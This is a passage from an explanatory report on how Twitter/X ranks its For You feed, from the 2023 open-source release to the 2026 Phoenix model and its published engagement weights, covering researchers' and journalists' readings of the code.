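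Outsiders could still see what Twitter chose to reward, and some of those choices looked good for users. Narayanan welcomed the heavy penalty for negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the software what they do not want. With the published weights, one percentage point of predicted negative feedback cancels about five and a half points of predicted replies. Brigadir and Boykis found that when a viewer gave negative feedback, the code also filtered out the tweets concerned for 14 days and then reduced the scores of related tweets for another 140.

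This protection depends on people using the controls, because the reply weight is the same for friendly and hostile conversations, as Brigadir and Boykis pointed out. In the audit of feeds recorded that February, participants wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so any similar penalties already in force were not enough to prevent this. After the release, someone drafted a security notice warning that groups could also abuse negative feedback to suppress an account by muting, blocking and unfollowing it together.

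Narayanan was also pleased that the formula did not appear to predict dwell time, since people stop to look at things they would never choose to like or share. Twitter had used dwell time as a signal in 2017 and may still have used it as an input to the predictions, but the formula had no weight for pausing on a tweet. Brigadir and Boykis noted one partial exception, the weight for staying in a conversation for two minutes. They thought it might guard against tweets that tempt people to open the replies and then disappoint them.

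Neither the formula nor the weights include regret. Unregretted time could have affected only the choice of weights, for instance if Twitter tested several sets and kept the one whose users regretted their time least. Brigadir and Boykis expected that Twitter tuned the weights through A/B tests, but found nothing in the release about which result Twitter was trying to improve.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) raised a more basic objection to adding the predictions together. A weighted sum makes every action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate, so a tweet that is unlikely to get replies can make up for it with enough predicted likes and reposts. They argued that this helps unreliable sources, whose tweets draw more quick reactions and fewer replies. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 American election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement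 with tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility sites with the same total engagement.

Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking and simulated how low-credibility tweets would spread under different rules. Changing the engagement weights did little to reduce these tweets' advantage, and sometimes increased it. The advantage shrank when they held back tweets expected to draw too few replies and quotes. The result depends on how accurate the simulation is, since they had to reconstruct the models that Twitter withheld. Their remedy also assumes that replies reflect thought, which may not be true of hostile replies.

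### Likes at 30 and replies at 1

On 1 April 2023, the day after the release, Peter Yang posted a very different list of weights, which Social Media Today repeated. Likes counted 30 times, retweets 20 times and replies only once. Replies were therefore the least valuable of the three actions in Yang's list but the most valuable in the other, so anyone trying to reach more people would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

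The numbers that put likes first came from Earlybird, Twitter's search index, where the light ranker chose tweets from followed accounts to send to the Heavy Ranker. Messing recognised the source from a reference to Lucene, the open-source search tool on which Earlybird was built. Pashanomics also found, in *Twitter Algorithm Review*, that the light ranker's scoring function gave likes and retweets more weight than replies, unlike the Heavy Ranker. Yang's list mixed these numbers with the Blue multiplier of 2 to 4, which belongs to a later stage of the pipeline.

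The numbers therefore applied to choosing candidate tweets, not to ordering the feed. They may not have been the weights Twitter used even for that, because Brigadir and Boykis found that the file held example weights and that the software loaded its real ones when it ran. Twitter's notes described the light ranker as a model last trained several years earlier that used "some very strange features". A tweet with few likes might have failed to become a candidate even if it was likely to get many replies, but the example weights do not show how often this happened.

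Landian News reported that Twitter explained the change to its published weights by saying the earlier ones were left over from Jack Dorsey's time. It is unclear which weights Twitter meant. As an example of the old weights, the outlet said a like counted for more than a retweet, which is true in the Earlybird list but not in either version of the README.

Others similarly misread a label in the code, which led to reports that Twitter was reducing the reach of tweets about the war in Ukraine. Messing found that the label belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature, and had no role in ranking ordinary tweets.

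### Musk's label and the reported boost

The most widely shared discovery was that the code recorded whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk, the last under the name "author_is_elon". In a live discussion on the day of the release, senior engineering manager Haofei Wang said the Musk label was "only for stats tracking purposes", Semafor reported. Other executives said Twitter had used the party labels to check whether it was promoting one group more than another, and comments in the code gave the same explanation. Musk said he had not known about the labels and ordered the party ones removed. Twitter deleted the code for all the labels from the public repository about two hours after publishing it.

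Another engineer, Brian Wichers, said the labels were about ten years old, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk comments on his name being hardcoded into Twitter's algorithm*. This is plausible for the party labels, but Twitter had little reason to track Musk separately a decade before he bought the company.

In the published code, the labels fed statistics and did not change any tweet's score, which supports Twitter's account. But Messing found that the statistics went to Twitter's A/B testing platform, which the company had used to decide whether to launch new features. If engineers rejected changes that reduced Musk's reach, the label would affect the ranking indirectly. The release does not show whether they did, and Twitter may have kept collecting the figures after deleting the label from the public code.

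People had reason to be suspicious. Six weeks earlier, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* had reported, based on interviews and internal documents, that engineers had boosted Musk's tweets on his orders. During the Super Bowl on 12 February, a tweet by President Joe Biden got nearly 29 million views and one by Musk got about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to California that night, and about 80 people worked on the problem. By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, Twitter was multiplying the scores of his tweets by 1,000 and exempting them from the filters that keep one account from flooding the feed. Many users opened the app and found a dozen or more of his tweets and replies.

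Under the weights published in March, a tweet would score about 123 if a viewer were certain to take every positive action in the table. A factor of 1,000 would raise the score of post A in the example from 0.235 to 235. Platformer reported that Twitter lowered the factor within days but did not remove it.

Musk called the report "bogus" and said a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*). The reporters stood by their story. Such a bug could explain why people saw so many of Musk's replies, but not the multiplier that Platformer described.

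In late March, Platformer also reported that Twitter had been boosting the visibility of 35 prominent accounts, among them Musk, the basketball player LeBron James and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to *Twitter is secretly boosting 35 users including LeBron James and Marc Andreessen* (Prakash, 2023), Twitter first drew up the list to monitor how changes to the algorithm affected influential users. If that is right, Twitter had begun using a measurement tool to promote accounts, which is what critics feared would happen with the author labels. The released code cannot confirm or refute either report, because Twitter left out most of the configuration files where such exceptions would appear.

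### The repository by 2025

On the day of the release, Musk said that Twitter would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and that the public code would include substantial improvements. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, counted only two substantive updates to the repository, in July 2023 and September 2025. They traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to see which parts of the code still ran.

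The September update rebuilt the For You feed but left old components from the 2023 code in place, including references to 17 engagement weights that the new version did not use. The explicit multipliers for paying subscribers were gone. Subscriber status was instead an input to the ranking model, which could raise or lower the score by an amount that cannot be determined from the code.

X kept the weighted sum, but the new code had 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default, which would give every tweet a weighted sum of zero. X loaded the real values separately and did not publish them in the update. The code allowed most weights to be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so outsiders could not tell which actions counted in a tweet's favour.

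Writers nevertheless kept citing the 2023 weights after X replaced the code. Social Media Today later presented them as current, including the weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, and *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the newer code, used them in its worked example. The writers could not know whether X still used these values. Bekavac and Mayer also found that five of the 30 new weights were for dwell time, the signal whose absence Narayanan had welcomed in 2023.

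## 2026: a new model, published weights and a turn to reading time

On 17 October 2025, Musk posted that X was aiming for "deletion of all heuristics" within four to six weeks. These are the hand-written rules that help decide what appears in the feed. TechSpot (2025) reported that Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI, would replace them by reading every post and watching every video, more than 100 million a day, to find what was most likely to interest each user. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new algorithm in seven days and again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published it on 20 January.

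The new system is built around Phoenix, a neural network with Grok's architecture. xAI wrote in its README, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature here is an input that an engineer designs for a model, such as a count of how often the viewer has liked the author's posts. The first half of the claim therefore covers the model's inputs, but not how X uses its predictions.

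### What Phoenix learns

Phoenix has two jobs. It starts by finding posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. One part of the network turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and another turns every post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$u \cdot v = \sum_j u_j v_j$$

If the viewer's list is (0.9, 0.1), a post with the list (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.75 and a post with (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.27, so the software picks the first. The real lists are much longer, and their numbers come from training. A separate store, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows.

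Phoenix then scores both groups together. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which relates the items in a sequence to one another. Here the sequence is the viewer's past engagement, such as likes, replies and shares. From this, Phoenix estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of 15 actions on a candidate post, from liking it to reporting it. The network can relate a candidate to the viewer's history but not to the other candidates, so a post gets the same probabilities whatever else is in the batch. The software then combines each post's probabilities in a weighted sum, as in 2023.

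By xAI's own description, Phoenix learns what is relevant from what users do, so it is not the Grok chatbot reading posts and judging their quality. The Heavy Ranker in the 2023 version also used predictions, although Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quoted Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, as saying that the 2023 version ranked posts by how many likes and shares they had, and the new one by how likely the viewer was to like or share them. The Heavy Ranker made its predictions from thousands of separate inputs, while Phoenix mostly uses the record of the viewer's actions.

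### Objections to the January code

X withheld the weights "for security reasons", although Twitter had published them in 2023. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and only pretended to be transparent, because nobody could use it for an audit. He also thought that moving decisions into neural networks meant even X's own engineers could not understand them. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the surrounding code does. When the code came out, Musk had conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed "massive improvements", but he said that users could at least watch X struggle to improve it, and that no other social media company allowed this.

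Gregor Wiedemann, of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in an expert opinion reproduced in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Musk no longer needed programmers to write a political preference into the code. A model trained on reactions learns to treat posts that provoke many reactions as interesting, and in his view populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of those reactions through anger and insults.

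Wiedemann is right that clean code cannot rule out a biased feed. The February 2023 audit had also found that ranked tweets were angrier than chronological ones. But he gave no measurements of Phoenix, and he overstated the earlier evidence when he said that previous code had revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The author labels in the 2023 code were used for statistics and did not change scores. His argument also leaves out the weights. A model that correctly predicts angry replies promotes the posts that provoke them only if X counts a reply in a post's favour, and in January nobody outside the company could check how much a reply counted.

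### May to July

The updates did not at first come every four weeks. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) records the next one on 15 May, almost four months after the first. It included a small trained version of Phoenix, a download of about 3 gigabytes, which anyone could use to run both the search for posts and the ranking. This partly met Lazzaroni's complaint that X had released the code for running the algorithm without the model it needed. But the small model had only two layers, and its predictions differed from those of the live feed. The update also added Grox, a set of programs that classify posts by subject and look for spam and rule-breaking. Grox comes closer than Phoenix to Musk's idea of an AI that reads everything.

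By late June, Musk was calling for "a complete overhaul of the algorithm". According to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), a writer for a news account about X quoted Musk and said that the old feed had felt like a community. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, agreed that X now showed less from friends of friends. He said it needed to show posts that keep up long-term relationships between users, and should not optimise only for consumption. None of the company's earlier formulas had stated this goal, and reading time would be a poor measure of it, because a short post from a friend takes little time to read.

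A fortnight later, X changed the ranking to favour mutual followers, people who follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) described a boost for posts, while *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) described one for replies. The code that X published in August supports the first description, though the weights add an important qualification about replies. On 15 July, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported Musk's promise to publish X's code more fully and noted that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

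### The August weights

The weights appeared on 13 August, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. The agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied them from X's repository:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote the post, or share it by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share it with the "native" share option | 2 |
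| Repost it | 1 |
| Like it | 0.5 |
| Click on it | 0.4 |
| Open a link in it | 0.2 |
| Expand a photo or open a video | 0.05 each |
| Stay on the post, per second | 0.004 |
| Open the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

*Business Insider*'s reading, as summarised by Social Media Today, gives the same figures for copied links, replies, quotes and direct messages. The weights for likes and reposts had not changed since 2023. The weight for a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5, and the list has no equivalent of the old weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

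These changes are enough to reverse the order of the two posts scored earlier with the 2023 weights. The viewer had a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B the chances were 5% and 10%, with a 1% chance of negative feedback. If that feedback takes the form of "not interested", the August weights give

$$S_A = 0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 5 = 0.15$$

$$S_B = 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 43.2 = 0.093$$

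In 2023, B led by 0.635 to 0.235. The comparison assumes that the probabilities stay the same, although Phoenix might predict different ones. The penalty for negative feedback is smaller than the old −74, but the reward for replies has shrunk proportionally more. One percentage point of predicted "not interested" now cancels 8.6 points of predicted replies, where a point of negative feedback used to cancel about 5.5. X also now weights each type of negative feedback separately. If the 1% were a chance of a block, B would score 0.213 and stay ahead.

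The mutual-follower change would rank B first again. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the repository, found that X adds 15 to the reply weight when an original post comes from a mutual follower. With a reply weight of 20, B scores 1.593. The change fits Bier's long-term relationships only narrowly, because the extra weight applies only to the chance of a reply and does little for a friend's holiday photo that the viewer would enjoy but not answer.

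### Why the weights are not a price list

After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A comment in X's code warns against such readings, partly because the weights multiply probabilities, not counts, as in 2023. JOPR noted that organised reporting could still hurt a post in other ways, such as through moderation or training data.

The other reason, which is new, is that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often the action happens, according to the comment. Suppose a typical viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link. The like contributes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score, and the copied link contributes 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01. The two actions contribute equally even though their weights differ by a factor of 40. Nobody can work out from the weights how much X values each action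 without knowing how common it is. This may be why a block lowers a post's score less than a mute does, although blocking someone is the stronger rejection.

Despite the warning, some exchange rates between predicted reactions still hold. In the formula, one percentage point of predicted copying always offsets 40 points of predicted liking. Li and Gao objected that the 2023 formula let a post make up for a lack of one reaction with enough of another, and their objection therefore also applies to this formula.

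### What people still set by hand

People still choose the weights and many of the adjustments made after the predictions are added up, even if X has removed the hand-made inputs. JOPR traced these adjustments in order. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the software compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every other post. It can also raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. The reductions for repeated authors and for accounts the reader doesn't follow are the same as in the 2023 code. Another step spreads similar posts apart, with the balance between score and variety set at 0.65.

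X added the rule for mutual followers, a heuristic, six months after announcing that it had eliminated most heuristics. Musk's phrase "deletion of all heuristics" describes how X predicts engagement much more accurately than it describes the feed.

X also uses hand-written rules to decide whether a post may appear at all, and applies more of them to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. JOPR counted 26 checks that no longer apply once the viewer follows the author. The reasoning is that a broad spam detector will catch some legitimate posts. Viewers lose little by missing a stranger's post, but they have asked to see posts from accounts they follow.

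### Time and regret in the formula

In the August formula, time could count for more than likes on many posts. Its weight of 0.004 is the smallest positive one in the table, but it is multiplied by the predicted number of seconds, while the weight for a like is multiplied by a probability, which can't exceed 1. If Phoenix predicts that the viewer will stay on post A for 30 seconds, time adds 0.12 to the post's score, more than the 0.10 from a 20% chance of a like. A predicted stay of five seconds adds 0.02. These sums assume that the model's output is in plain seconds, and JOPR cautioned that the model may rescale it.

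The formula gives regretted seconds the same weight as any others. In October 2023, Musk wrote that the algorithm "tries to optimize time spent on X", according to Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023). The formula is closer to that description than to his goal of unregretted time. X also cited time spent as evidence of success in January, when Bier said that new users were spending more time on the platform, according to Social Media Today.

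The large negative weights are the part of the formula closest to a measure of regret. Presumably nobody clicks "not interested" on something they value, as Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed of "See less often", so a prediction of that click is a reasonable sign that the viewer will regret the post. The absence of a click is much weaker evidence that they won't. Someone who spends an evening reading quarrels may never click the button, because each post was absorbing at the time and they only later regretted the evening as a whole.

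The August code contains a survey, which could ask about regret. JOPR found that it takes the twelfth place in the feed when it appears. JOPR's description does not include the question, so the survey may or may not be about regret. None of the listed weights applies to a survey answer or to a prediction of one. X could still use the answers to choose among sets of weights, as Twitter could have in 2023, or to judge whether a new version of the feed is better than the old one. The evidence for unregretted time as a working goal therefore consists of the penalties for negative feedback, which Twitter already had, and a survey whose question is unknown.

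### Reading time and reply bait

Musk's October 2026 announcement again concerned the time users spend on posts. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented the new models as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK was more cautious, noting that X had not said when the models would reach users or how much influence they would have alongside the existing signals. Since the August formula already rewarded predicted seconds, better predictions of viewing time would change the feed even if the weights stayed the same. Whether someone reads to the end is a different measure, and readers can still regret a post they finished. Rewarding completion would favour a short post that people finish over a long one they abandon halfway, even if they spent more seconds on the long one.

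The changes after August are harder to establish. The fullest account is a list posted in early December by Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model. His August figure for "not interested" and his weights for mutes, blocks and reports match Foreground Digital's, which is some reason to trust his reading, but his thread is the only source for the later figures. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the weight of "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December.

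Mick concluded that the penalty for "not interested" has increased, and the number itself is larger. But he also gave the weight of a like as 0.708, up from 0.5. One predicted "not interested" therefore offset 86.4 predicted likes in August and 78.7 in December, so the penalty has shrunk relative to likes. If an ordinary reply still has a weight of 5, the penalty has grown relative to replies, and post A would now score 0.19 and post B −0.02, which would put B in the band at the bottom of the feed.

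Mick also described new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X added the labels on 19 November but left them switched off. In the December release, the software began looking them up for the top 200 candidates. X says of posts labelled as reply bait, "Predicted replies are not counted". With that label, Post B would lose 0.5 points, nearly all of its positive score. Mick could not confirm that X was already discounting replies this way, because the final switch is not in the public code. He thought it likely, since X would have little reason to look up labels for 200 posts and ignore them.

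The labels address a weakness that the formula has had since 2023, when it counted solicited replies the same as any others. They seem less suited to the loop that Epstein and colleagues suspected, in which people reply to posts that offend them, because a post can provoke hundreds of angry replies without soliciting any. Mick found another measure that might apply there, a 70% cut for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts or link clicks for their number of likes, which X calls "negativity" in the code. It was switched off, as was a score for finishing a video, which had a weight of zero.

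### What outsiders can check

X's August release met the most specific objection to the January code. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was publishing, and that they could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carried the interview, also reported a new settings page called "Under the Hood", where anyone who has posted at least ten times in a month can download a file that shows whether X has labelled their account or posts. The file lets users find out about some of the restrictions on their own reach, which the 2023 release did not.

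*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists parts that X has kept private: the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the instructions that Grox follows, some of the rule files, the code that assembles a user's history, and several cut-off values, which X replaced with 9.99. The model's parameters matter most. Without them, an outsider can look up what X does with a 10% chance of a reply, but not which posts get that prediction or whether the model systematically gives it to posts with one kind of politics. Thickstun's objection has become narrower since January, and Wiedemann's still stands.

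Several Slashdot readers doubted that the published code was what X ran. One expected the code in general to be genuine, but not the settings that X can change on a live system. To check, outsiders would have to take a sample of users, compute their feeds with the live model and the published weights, and compare the results with what X showed those users. They cannot do this without access from X, and none of these accounts of the August release describes anyone receiving it.
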